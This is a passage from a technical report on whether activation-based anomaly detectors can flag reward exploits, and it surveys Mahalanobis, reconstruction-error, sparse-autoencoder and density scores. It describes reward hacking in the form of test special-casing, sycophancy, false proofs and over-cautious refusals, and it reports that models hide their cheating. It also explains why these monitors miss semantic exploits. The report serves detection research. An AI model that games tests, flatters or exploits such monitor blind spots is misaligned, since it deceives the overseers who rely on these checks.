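# Do Feature-Space Anomaly Detectors Catch Semantic Reward Exploits or Only Surface Oddities?

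## What is a reward exploit, and what does an anomaly detector look for?

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system earns a high score on its training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. A reward exploit is a single output that does this, such as an essay that an automatic marker scores highly because it is long, or a program that passes its tests because it contains the expected answers. Feature-space anomaly detection is one proposed way to find such outputs. The detector fits a statistical description to the numbers a neural network computes internally when it processes trusted examples, then flags any new example whose numbers lie far from that description.

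An anomaly detector is appealing because it doesn't need examples of the exploit. Developers can train a filter on cheating they have already seen, but they have no examples of cheating they haven't thought of. However, a text may lie far from the trusted examples either because its reasoning is corrupt or because its formatting is strange. A detector that responds only to formatting would miss the exploits that people also find hardest to spot.

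### How training comes to reward the wrong thing

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, some procedure gives each answer a score (the reward), and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

For open-ended chat, that procedure is often a learned reward model. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a second network learns to predict their choices. Its predictions then replace human judgments, because training uses too many answers for people to read. For code, developers can instead use an automatic checker, typically a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its results with the correct ones. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing tests as a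 proxy for working code.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at writing a difficult function. Seven try to solve the problem and fail. The eighth hard-codes the correct outputs for the tested inputs and passes. Only the eighth earns the reward, so the update makes attempts like it more likely, regardless of why it passed. Rogero calls it "almost tautologically true" that successful hacking during training strengthens the habit.

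Flaws in a learned reward model arise differently, because the model can pick up accidental patterns in the judgments it was trained on. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites language models whose text scored very highly under the learned reward but badly with human raters. Rogero recounts a case at OpenAI, which built a reward model to give its systems a "nerdy" personality. The reward model scored outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures higher than comparable outputs that didn't. The models trained with it began mentioning creatures, OpenAI fine-tuned newer models on their outputs, and several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins excessively.

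### Four cases, and where the fault shows

Goblins are easy to notice. Other exploits aren't, and four kinds between them cover the range that a detector has to deal with.

Padded or over-cautious answers exploit a reward model that has learned to favour length or safe-sounding language. The model being trained restates the question, piles up caveats, or gives a stock refusal to a harmless request. Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose suggest in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) that it may arise because models respond to the effect of flattery on their supervisors, who don't know that it affects them.

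Plausible wrong reasoning is an argument that reads well but contains a false step, such as a proof that divides by a quantity that might be zero. A hurried grader accepts it. The last case is code that special-cases the tests. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) distinguishes several forms, including a lookup table that holds the output for every visible test input and a chain of if-else statements that matches those inputs exactly.

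For a detector, these cases differ in where the fault shows. A surface exploit shows in style or form, so someone who didn't understand the subject could pick out the padding by counting words and the stock refusals by their repeated phrases. A semantic exploit looks normal in style, and its fault lies in what the output says or does. The reply "Yes, you're right, the bridge opened in 1932" is honest if the date is correct and may be sycophantic if the bridge opened in 1934, but the words are the same either way. The false proof and the special-cased program are also semantic exploits if their layout is ordinary. The distinction applies to individual outputs rather than to kinds of behaviour, since a sycophantic reply that gushes for three paragraphs has a surface fault as well as a semantic one.

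TRACE, a benchmark of 517 coding conversations built by Deshpande and colleagues, uses "syntactic" and "semantic" in nearly the opposite sense. It classes an exploit as syntactic if it works on the mechanics of the evaluation, which includes targeting specific tests. Its semantic group includes style manipulation, such as flooding a program with comments. This report classifies exploits by where the fault shows, which makes targeting specific tests semantic and comment flooding superficial. Applying TRACE's results for the two groups to this report's distinction would therefore get them partly backwards.

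How often current models cheat depends heavily on the model and the test. In late 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, averaged over 25 scenarios. Asking a model whether it cheated works poorly. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that every model tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat some of the time. The models did not reliably admit it afterwards, and their written reasoning often did not mention it, which is a reason to want a detector that doesn't rely on a model's admissions or its written reasoning.

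### The first proposal: distance from a trusted policy

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, proposed treating reward hacking as an anomaly detection problem. They trained agents in four simulated environments (traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and an Atari game) with nine flawed rewards. In one traffic task, the true aim was short commutes, but the flawed reward was high average speed. Agents with small networks let cars merge from a ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks kept the merging cars stopped on the ramp, so highway traffic kept its pace and the average speed rose.

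That task was the only one they checked in which the flawed and true rewards were negatively correlated. In the others, the two mostly rose and fell together, but some agents still learned to raise the flawed reward while lowering the true one. A designer therefore can't rule out hacking by confirming that a proxy reward usually tracks the true one. Some of the shifts also came abruptly as the networks grew.

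Pan and colleagues tested whether a detector could identify a bad policy (the learned rule by which an agent chooses actions) by how much it differed from a trusted one. For each task, they provided a trusted policy from a small or medium-sized network and a set of other policies, which one of the researchers had labelled acceptable or problematic based on their true reward. The detector ran the unknown policy and, at regular steps, compared the probabilities that the two policies gave to each possible action in the same situation. It then summarized the differences as one number, either their mean or their range over the run.

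The detectors were graded by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a random exploit gets a higher anomaly score than a random honest answer. Suppose two exploits score 9 and 4, and four honest answers score 2, 3, 5 and 6. The exploit scores higher in six of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means that the exploits look more normal to the detector than the honest answers do.

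The detectors' performance varied by task. On the pandemic task, a detector that used the mean gap reached an AUROC of 0.45, worse than guessing, while one that used the range reached 0.88. On a traffic task whose reward covered only part of the road, the mean did better than the range, by 0.75 to 0.57. Each of the three reported detectors fell below 0.60 on at least one task. The samples were also tiny. The pandemic task had 13 policies, six of them problematic, which makes 42 pairs of a problematic and an unproblematic policy, so reversing the order of one pair moves the AUROC by more than 0.02. This is too little evidence to rank the detectors. But the most useful summary of the gaps differed between tasks, and a developer without labelled hacks would have had no way to choose one.

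### From actions to activations

Pan and colleagues judged whole policies by comparing their visible actions. With a language model, the aim is usually to judge one answer at a time, and a detector can compare the network's internal features instead of actions. Johnston and colleagues study this approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection. They hypothesize that anomalous behaviour produces statistical outliers in those features, even when nobody knows what triggers it.

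The features are mostly activations. A language model splits text into short pieces and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each piece, several thousand numbers long in a model of modest size. Each list is an activation vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Texts that the model processes similarly tend to produce nearby points.

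A detector needs a reference set of trusted examples that define what is normal. This could be a thousand answers to school mathematics problems that a teacher has checked. Johnston and colleagues took theirs from easy questions on which the model behaved as it should, and tested the detector on harder ones. The anomaly score measures how unusual a new vector is compared with the reference set. For example, if some internal number averages 2 across the checked answers, with a typical deviation of 0.5, a new answer with a value of 5 is six deviations from the average and gets a high score. Real scores combine thousands of such dimensions, and different scores weight them differently.

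A supervised probe is a small classifier trained on the same activations, using labelled examples such as 500 sycophantic answers and 500 honest ones. It learns a direction in the activation space that separates the two groups. The anomaly detector is fitted only to honest answers, so any large departure from them raises its score, whether or not the answer is sycophantic.

A toy calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose activations have 1,000 independent directions, each with a standard deviation of 1 across honest answers, and an exploit shifts the average by 3 along one direction and changes nothing else. A probe that has found this direction reaches an AUROC of about 0.98. A detector that measures overall distance from the centre adds up the squared deviations in all 1,000 directions. For honest answers, this sum has an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 45, and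 the exploit raises the average by only 9. The detector's AUROC is therefore about 0.56, even though its input contains all the information the probe used.

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a monitor in use runs at only one. A more practical measure is the true-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate (TPR at 5% FPR), which is the share of exploits the detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 5% of honest answers. Among 1,000 honest answers and 100 exploits, that threshold produces 50 false alarms, and if 30 of the exploits score above it, the TPR is 30%. In the toy case, the probe would catch about 91% of exploits at this false-positive rate and the distance detector would catch 7% or 8%, compared with 5% for random flagging. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 would catch only about a third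 of the exploits at the same rate.

The toy case separates three findings that people often conflate: that the activations carry information about the exploit, that the exploit is an outlier, and that finding it required looking inside the network. A successful probe shows only the first, while an unsupervised score needs the second. The first two don't establish the third, because a careful reader or a program that sees only the text might have found the same exploit.

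### Matched controls

A high AUROC doesn't show what the detector responded to. Johnston and colleagues encountered this problem with models trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and by a faulty rule when the name was "Bob". The reference set contained only Alice prompts, so a detector could do well by flagging unfamiliar names, regardless of how the model reached its answer. They replaced the two names with 16 of each type and tested on names absent from the reference set, so that the names in honest and faulty examples were equally unfamiliar. When they applied a standard distance score to Mistral 7B's activations, detection did not improve on any task except modular addition, and it got much worse on many.

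The remedy is a matched control, an honest example that shares the exploit's task, length and style, so that only the fault differs. For the false proof, it would be a correct proof of the same statement in the same style. For the special-cased program, it would be a real solution of similar layout and length. For sycophancy, it would be a warm "you're right" to a user who is right. A detector catches a semantic exploit only if it scores the exploit higher than these controls. If it separates exploits from honest answers in general but not from the matched controls, it has detected a difference in topic, length or tone.

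Good controls take work to build, and few datasets include them. Deshpande and colleagues partly supplied them in TRACE by writing the honest conversations as negations of particular exploits, so a judge must think to see that nothing is wrong. But each honest conversation has its own scenario, so the controls match the exploits by type, not by task.

The standard may be stricter than some uses require. If wrong proofs happen to come with odd formatting, a formatting detector will find them, and a company that screens outputs may not care why it flagged them. Such a detector can be worth running, but it will also flag every honest answer with the same formatting. It will also miss the wrong proofs if further training removes their odd formatting, which can happen without weakening the exploit.

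### Bad and rare

An anomaly score measures rarity, and a semantic exploit can be bad without being rare. Language models learn from text written by people, who often argue badly and flatter each other. Forums contain many confident false proofs, letters of recommendation contain a lot of unchecked praise, and honest programs often hard-code values for good reasons. Because the model has been trained to predict such text, a fluent wrong argument may well produce typical activations.

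A developer can respond by admitting only expert-verified answers to the reference set, which keeps wrong arguments out of it. The detector may still miss a new wrong argument, because a false step may change the network's activations much less than a change of subject or a longer sentence would. Only experiments can show whether the false step changes the activations enough to stand out from other variation.

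Unusual scores, like unusual activations, can be an unreliable sign of an exploit. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that evaluators at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, first looked for cheating in runs with anomalously high scores. They then read every run in the three groups of tasks where this search had found hacks, and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and earned unremarkable scores. Exploits can also be the usual behaviour. Rogero cites METR's later finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a test suite called MirrorCode. A detector fitted on an unchecked sample of those runs would have treated cheating as normal and the honest runs as outliers.

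## How are the anomaly scores computed, and what do they weight most?

Every anomaly score needs a rule for weighing changes in different directions of activation space against each other. The common scores use different rules, so a wrong proof that is an extreme outlier under one score can look ordinary under another, even if both use the same reference set.

### Mahalanobis distance

For a single internal number with mean μ and variance λ (the average squared deviation from the mean) over the reference set, (x − μ)²/λ is the square of a new value x's distance from the mean in standard deviations. It measures how unusual x is, whether x is above or below the mean.

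Adding up these squares over all the entries of an activation vector would count some evidence twice, because many entries rise and fall together. Mahalanobis distance avoids this by rotating the axes. The covariance matrix Σ records the variance of each entry in the reference set and how each pair of entries varies together. It always has a set of perpendicular directions, called principal components, along which the reference vectors are uncorrelated. Call the variances along them λ₁, λ₂, …, λ_d, from largest to smallest, and let yᵢ be the new vector's displacement from the mean along direction i. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then

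D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d

The middle expression is the usual definition. The sum follows because inverting Σ keeps its directions and turns each variance λᵢ into 1/λᵢ. A displacement therefore counts for more in directions where the reference answers vary less. *ReMaD* (2026) equivalently describes this as measuring straight-line distance after rescaling the space so that the reference set has a variance of one in every direction.

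The formula works on any list of numbers, so developers can apply it to raw activations, to the outputs of a sparse autoencoder (as Johnston and colleagues did), or to the compressed "information-bottleneck" layer of some reward models.

D² also ranks vectors by probability. A Gaussian distribution fitted to the reference set has the log density

log p(x) = −½ D²(x) − ½ log det Σ − (d/2) log 2π

Only the first term changes from one vector to another, so a larger D² always means a lower density under that Gaussian. This matches the true probabilities only if the reference activations form a single elliptical cloud, densest at its centre. A developer can compute D² for data of any shape, but if the activations don't form such a cloud, a distant vector isn't necessarily improbable.

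### A large content shift and a small style shift

In a simplified example, activations might have only two directions, one that tracks an answer's content and one that tracks its style. The reference answers have a variance of 4 in content but only 0.01 in style, because they all follow one house style. One new answer makes an unusual argument in the usual style and lies 3 away from the mean in content. Another makes an ordinary argument in a slightly odd style and lies 0.5 away from the mean in style.

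In plain distance, the unusual argument is six times as far from the centre as the odd style, but it adds only 3²/4 = 2.25 to D², while the odd style adds 0.5²/0.01 = 25. With a Gaussian reference set in two dimensions, 1% of honest answers score above 9.21, so a developer who accepts that false-alarm rate sets the threshold there. The odd style raises an alarm, but the unusual argument isn't flagged because it scores lower than about a third of honest answers.

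The formula gives a direction more weight when the reference answers vary less along it, whether the direction represents style or content. The developer chooses the reference answers, and if all of them are correct, the content variance might fall to 0.04. A content shift of 1 would then add 1²/0.04 = 25 to the score, instead of the earlier 0.25, and the detector would flag it.

This is the best case for catching a semantic exploit with an anomaly score, and it depends on whether the network represents correctness along its own direction. Suppose instead that the content direction mixes correctness with topic, and topic accounts for 3.9 of the original variance of 4. Removing every wrong answer from the reference set then leaves a variance of at least 3.9, so the same shift of 1 adds at most about 0.26. The developer could shrink the variance further by restricting the reference set to one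 topic, but the detector would then flag honest answers on other topics.

The weights also depend on the small constant that is commonly added to every variance to avoid dividing by zero. For vectors with 4,096 entries, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct values to estimate, and with 4,096 reference examples or fewer, the estimated variance in some direction is exactly zero. In the first version of the example, the style shift scored eleven times higher than the content shift. Adding 0.1 to each variance makes the scores nearly equal, at 0.25/0.11 = 2.27 for the style shift and 9/4.1 = 2.20 for the content shift.

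### Dilution

If the data shift along one direction, ordinary variation in the others can hide the shift, as in the earlier toy case with 1,000 directions. How well it does so depends on the shift's size and the number of directions.

For an honest Gaussian vector, each term of D² has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the total has a mean of d and a variance of 2d. An exploit that shifts one direction by δ standard deviations raises the mean by δ² and the variance by 4δ². If both sets of scores roughly follow bell curves,

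AUROC ≈ Φ(δ² / √(4d + 4δ²))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. With δ = 5 and d = 4,096, the fraction is 25/128, or about 0.19, and the AUROC is about 0.58. With 128 dimensions, the fraction is 25/24.7 and the AUROC rises to about 0.84. A probe that reads only the shifted direction has an AUROC of Φ(5/√2), which is above 0.999 in either case. At a 5% false-positive rate, the same approximation has the Mahalanobis detector catching about 9% of the exploits in 4,096 dimensions and a little under half in 128.

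We can check the approximation above against a simulation in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021). ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the reference set.) The simulation has two classes of normal points in 1,024 dimensions. The classes differ only along the first direction, where they are centred on −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The outliers sit at −3 and +3, eight standard deviations from the nearest class, so the first direction alone is enough to separate them perfectly from the normal points. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.8313, and the approximation gives 0.834.

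### Which directions carry the signal?

Dilution suggests dropping most of the directions, but a developer without examples of the exploit has to guess which ones to keep.

In an influential early study, *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) took an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used photographs of house numbers as outliers. They split the 512 principal components of the network's final features into the first nine, which held about 70% of the variance, and the remaining 503, then tested each group on two tasks.

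| Components used | Accuracy at naming the class | AUROC for detecting outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 94.1% | 0.8809 |
| 10 to 512 | 20.5% | 0.9405 |
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.9392 |

On their own, the low-variance components detected outliers as well as the full distance did, even though their accuracy at classifying photographs was close to the 10% expected from guessing. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that the score relies mostly on information the classifier doesn't need. The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because the detection scores measured distance from the nearest class mean, while the accuracy test did not subtract class means. When Kamoi and Kobayashi measured distance from the overall mean instead, components 10 to 512 still reached 0.9394.

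The experiment can't establish that Mahalanobis distance ignores meaning and responds to style. House numbers differ from animals and vehicles both in subject and in how the pictures look, so either difference could have produced the signal in the low-variance components. The result also may not carry over to language models, because training a classifier on ten labels encourages it to concentrate the relevant content in a few directions, and a model that predicts text has no such short list of labels.

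Later work found the opposite pattern when the outliers looked more like the reference set. Ren and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the reference set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. Both contain small, similar-looking photographs, but of different kinds of object. The outliers stood out along the 120 directions with the largest variance. Along the rest, they were about as far from the mean as normal images, and those directions dominated the total score, which held the AUROC to 0.7498. Keeping only the top 76 directions raised it to 0.7972. This test is closer to a semantic exploit than the one with house numbers, because the content changes while the look mostly stays the same. The result suggests that inverse-variance weighting can make such cases harder to detect.

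The most useful directions for detection also vary between networks. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) recomputed the Mahalanobis distance for a range of image models using only the highest-variance directions, then only the lowest. One vision transformer did best with the low-variance directions. Some models came close to their best with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. A large average gap between outliers and normal images along many directions did not guarantee good detection.

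*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) partly supports the early explanation. It removes from each image's features the part aligned with the classifier's weights for the predicted class, then scores the direction of what is left. This score had an average AUROC of 0.813 across five image models, against 0.806 for a standard score based on the classifier's confidence. The leftover part contains information about outliers, but it includes both high- and low-variance directions. Plain Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.636 to 0.879 across the same five models.

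Researchers now design scores around conflicting views of the low-variance directions. *ReMaD* discards them as noise that the distance would magnify. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) hypothesises that colour changes in image artefacts lie along high-variance directions, where Mahalanobis-type scores penalise them too little. Both can be right about their own data. But all of this evidence on individual directions comes from image models, and it doesn't show where a false step in a proof would appear in a language model.

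### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues proposed a way to reduce dilution without choosing directions by hand. It requires a reference set sorted into classes, such as types of question. Their score subtracts a background distance from the distance to each class:

RMDₖ(x) = Dₖ²(x) − D₀²(x)

Dₖ² is the squared distance from the mean of class k, using a covariance matrix shared by all classes. D₀² is the squared distance from the overall mean, using a covariance matrix fitted to the whole reference set without regard to class. The anomaly score is the smallest value of Dₖ² − D₀² over all classes. Since each distance stands in for a log density, the difference acts as a likelihood ratio between the best-fitting class and the reference set.

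Their simulation shows how the subtraction works. In the 1,023 directions where the classes don't differ, the two distances are almost equal and cancel. Along the first direction, an outlier at 3 is eight standard deviations from its nearest class, which adds 64 to Dₖ². The background Gaussian covers both classes, so its variance there is about 1.06, and the outlier adds only 9/1.06, or about 8.5, to D₀². Subtracting leaves a difference of more than 55 without the noise from the other directions, and the AUROC rises from 0.8313 to 1.

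On real data, the gain from the relative score depended on the network's training. Ren and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model, on CLINC, a benchmark in which some user requests match none of the known intents. Before any task-specific training, plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.7548 and the relative version 0.9198. After they fine-tuned BERT to classify the known intents, the plain version reached 0.9792 and the relative version 0.9762. They conjecture that fine-tuning makes most features distinguish known from unknown intents, which leaves little background to subtract.

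Plain Mahalanobis distance can also get worse at detecting anomalies as the underlying model improves. Training a classifier of bacterial DNA for longer raised its test accuracy from 82.2% to 85.7% but lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.6619 to 0.5310. The relative score improved along with accuracy and then levelled off.

The subtraction can hide semantic exploits. In the earlier reference set, every answer is correct and the content variance is 0.04. If the answers are sorted by subject, and correct answers have the same mean and variance along the content direction in every subject, a shift of 1 adds 25 to both Dₖ² and D₀². The shift therefore adds nothing to the relative score and raises no alarm. The relative score keeps the directions that separate the developer's classes from one another, and correctness won't be among them if all the classes contain only correct answers.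 With a single class, the two distances are identical and the score is always zero.

### Reconstruction error

Another family of scores compresses an activation vector, rebuilds it, and measures what went missing. The simplest compressor keeps the displacements along the first k principal components and sets the others to zero. The squared reconstruction error is then

E(x) = yₖ₊₁² + yₖ₊₂² + … + y_d²

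The score gives the first k directions no weight at all. It counts the remaining ones at face value, without dividing by their variance.

With two directions and k = 1, the compressor keeps content, the direction with the larger variance. It rebuilds the answer with the unusual argument perfectly, so the error is 0, and it would still be 0 if the content shift were 300 instead of 3. The answer with the odd style has an error of 0.5² = 0.25. Honest answers have an average error of 0.01, and 1% exceed about 0.066, so the detector flags the oddly styled answer.

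Restricting the reference set to correct answers doesn't help reconstruction error detect a content shift. The content variance falls to 0.04, but this is still larger than the style variance of 0.01, so the compressor keeps content and the error for a content shift remains 0. Mahalanobis distance flagged a content shift of 1 in this situation. The developer could make reconstruction error respond by adding correct answers in many different styles. If that raised the style variance to 1, the compressor would keep style instead, and a content shift of 1 would produce an error of 1, compared with a typical error of 0.04.

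*MaRS* (2026) combines the two approaches by computing the Mahalanobis distance of the residual, the part the compressor did not rebuild. In the image data it analyses, outliers deviated from the reference set 1.64 times as much in the residual's low-variance directions as in its high-variance ones, measured relative to the reference variance.

For language models, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as the compressor. An SAE has far more units than the activation vector x has entries, but only a few are active for any input. Its encoder computes the unit strengths z = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as Dz. Training minimises ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the units. Unlike principal components, an SAE can use different directions for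 different inputs.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, built an "energy score" from two signs that an SAE is struggling:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which unit i is active. A unit active on 1% of examples adds about 4.6 times its activation strength to the score, one active on half of them adds nothing, and one active on 90% lowers the score. The score is therefore high when the activations are hard to reconstruct or when rare units are active.

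They tested it on a small language model trained from scratch on children's stories without typos. With typos in 20% of the words, the energy score separated clean from corrupted text with an AUROC of 0.815, against 0.762 for Mahalanobis distance, though the two scores were almost uncorrelated. With typos in 80% of the words, the AUROCs were 0.999 and 0.982. Typos are superficial, so these results show sensitivity to form. The average score also rose from 527.9 on the stories to 558.0 on modern poetry and 600.4 on Shakespeare, but Shakespeare differs from children's stories in subject as well as style, so that comparison is harder to interpret.

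A plausible wrong argument could pass both parts of the energy score. The second part sums over units individually, so it can't detect an unusual combination of familiar units. For example, a proof that divides by a quantity that might be zero may activate units for algebra, division and zero, which are all common in honest proofs. Only the reconstruction term could respond to the combination, and only if the SAE reconstructed it poorly.

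The SAE's training data matters too, because it determines both s and the frequencies pᵢ. Suresh and colleagues used an existing SAE trained on a public collection of chatbot conversations in their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. If flattery is common in that kind of data, the SAE will have learned to rebuild it and flattery will score as normal, even if a developer carefully vets a separate reference set.

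SAE-based detectors can score inputs without using reconstruction error. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained their SAEs to minimise that error, then discarded the decoders. Their score is the cosine similarity between an image's SAE activations and the average activations for its predicted class, so it depends on the units' relative activations and ignores their overall strength. On a vision transformer, it averaged an AUROC of 0.924 for outliers with unfamiliar content, compared with 0.894 for Mahalanobis distance.

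### Density estimates

Mahalanobis distance can be misleading when the reference set has more than one cluster. Suppose half of the reference answers are algebra, centred on −5 along some direction, and half are poetry, centred on +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to both has a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. An answer at 0 resembles neither group, but its Mahalanobis distance is zero, the most normal score possible.

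A Gaussian mixture fits several Gaussians to the data. Its density is p(x) = π₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_mN(x; μ_m, Σ_m), where each N has its own mean and covariance and the weights π add up to 1. The anomaly score is −log p(x). With one Gaussian for algebra and one for poetry, the answer at 0 lies five standard deviations from each, and the density there is about 134,000 times lower than at the centre of either. But within each Gaussian, the mixture still divides by variance as Mahalanobis distance does, so a deviation in a low-variance style direction raises the score more than an equal deviation in a high-variance content direction.

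The Gaussian can also fit poorly when the vectors vary in length. Janiak and colleagues tried dividing each vector by its length before fitting. Across 12 image models, this lowered the average false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate from 37.2% to 36.0%.

A normalizing flow drops the assumption of elliptical clouds. It is a reversible neural network g, trained to turn the reference vectors into points that follow a standard Gaussian. The density of a vector is the Gaussian density of its transformed point, corrected for how much the network stretches space at that location:

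log p(x) = log N(g(x); 0, I) + log |det J(x)|

J(x) is the matrix of the network's derivatives at x. If g only subtracts the mean and rescales each principal component to a variance of one, the second term is constant and the score ranks vectors exactly as Mahalanobis distance does. In the one comparison that Ren and colleagues report, with CIFAR-100 as the reference set and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the more flexible flows did only slightly better than plain Mahalanobis distance, with an AUROC of 0.7610 against 0.7491. Subtracting a background flow raised the flows' AUROC to 0.7834, still below the 0.8101 of the relative Gaussian score.

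Local outlier factor uses local density instead of a fitted shape. It finds the k reference vectors nearest to the new one and takes the inverse of the average distance to them as the local density. To steady the estimate, it counts each distance as at least the distance from that neighbour to its own k-th nearest neighbour. The factor is the average density around the neighbours divided by the density around the new vector. If the new vector's average distance is 0.6 and each neighbour's is 0.2, the factor is 3, while a value near 1 is normal. In the original two-direction example, with a large reference set, the content shift of 3 is among other honest answers and gets a factor near 1, while the style shift of 0.5 is in a region with no reference vectors and gets a high factor.

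Scores based on neighbours need a dense reference set, which is hard to get in many dimensions. Yang and colleagues tested a related score, the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, on a vision transformer. Its AUROC was 0.778 when the reference set included all the training images, but below 0.5 when it included only 1% or 10% of them.

### The scores on language-model activations

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) compared several of these scores on six language models. They fitted each detector to activations from about 206,000 safe examples, taken at the last token of the model's own response. The anomalies were requests for harmful content, toxic language and adversarial attacks designed to bypass a model's safety training.

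They also tested two scores of their own, both based on clustering the safe examples in an SAE's unit space. One score measures a new example's distance from the nearest cluster centre, using only the units that are most often active on safe data. The other uses a reconstruction error, with a separate selection of units and a small adjustment to the SAE for each cluster. The table gives averages over the five larger models.

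| Score | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 0.48 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.903 | 0.61 |
| Distance from cluster centre, frequent SAE units | 0.904 | 0.47 |
| SAE reconstruction error by cluster | 0.909 | 0.62 |
| Supervised probe | 0.986 | 0.94 |

The four unsupervised scores have nearly the same AUROC, but at a 5% false-positive rate two of them catch about three-fifths of the anomalies and the other two catch fewer than half. The probe catches 94%. These results show that distance and density scores can work on language-model activations, but they aren't evidence about semantic exploits, because a harmful request differs from ordinary instructions in topic and often in wording.

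The clusters matter for dilution because activations within them vary mostly along a few directions. For an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 72 principal components held 90% of the variance in a space of 16,384 SAE units, and 22 were enough within a typical cluster. Low variance in the remaining directions doesn't by itself prevent dilution in Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each of them to count as much as the main ones. Restricting the centre-distance score to the frequent units raised its AUROC from 0.781 to 0.900 on one 20-billion-parameter model and from 0.766 to 0.856 on a 26-billion-parameter one, but changed little on the other four. This selection would also drop a unit that responded only to some new exploit, because that unit would be inactive on safe data.

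Chen and colleagues then added harmless sentence-completion questions and ordinary assistant conversations, both from unfamiliar sources, to the safe test data. The AUROC of the centre-distance score fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across the six models, and was below 0.5 on three of them. Adjusting the score for each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data, raised the AUROC above 0.96 on every model, but the detector is then no longer unsupervised.

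## On ordinary benchmarks, do these scores react to meaning or to style?

Chen and colleagues' results can't show whether the scores responded to the topic of the harmful requests or to their wording. Other researchers have tried to separate content from style by choosing outliers that differ from a reference set mainly in one or the other, then measuring how well a score distinguishes the outliers from that set. None of these outliers is a reward exploit, but the experiments show what the scores respond to when the difference is known in advance.

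### Semantic and background shift in text

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021), an early study of this kind, divides any representation of a text into semantic features φₛ, which vary with the label a classifier must predict, and background features φ_b, which have the same distribution whatever the label. In film reviews labelled positive or negative, "beautifully" is a semantic feature and "movie" is a background one, so moving from film reviews to book reviews is mostly a background shift. A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system is a semantic shift because it fits none of the system's labels.

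If the two parts are independent, the probability of a label y given a text x is

p(y | x) ∝ p(φₛ | y) p(φ_b | y) p(y) ∝ p(φₛ | y) p(y)

The background term is the same for every label, so it cancels. A classifier's confidence should therefore respond to semantic shift and ignore background shift. A density estimate responds to both, because p(x) = p(φₛ) p(φ_b) falls when either part becomes unusual, so ordinary variation in the background can hide a small semantic change.

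Arora and colleagues tested this on 14 pairs of datasets, two with mainly semantic shift and 12 with mainly background shift. For confidence, they fine-tuned a classifier on the reference set and took the highest probability it gave to any label. For density, they fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on the reference texts and computed the perplexity of each new text, exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)), where T is the number of tokens (the short pieces the model splits text into). Perplexity is high when the model gives low probability to the tokens in the text. Because perplexity estimates density over text, these results bear on feature-space scores only by analogy. For comparison, they also trained a classifier on word counts, using labelled reference texts and outliers.

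The table gives AUROCs for five of the 14 pairs and for a further test on edited reviews.

| Reference set | Outliers | Main shift | Perplexity | Confidence | Word counts, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 | 0.720 |
| Four classes of Wikipedia article | Ten other classes | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 | 0.996 |
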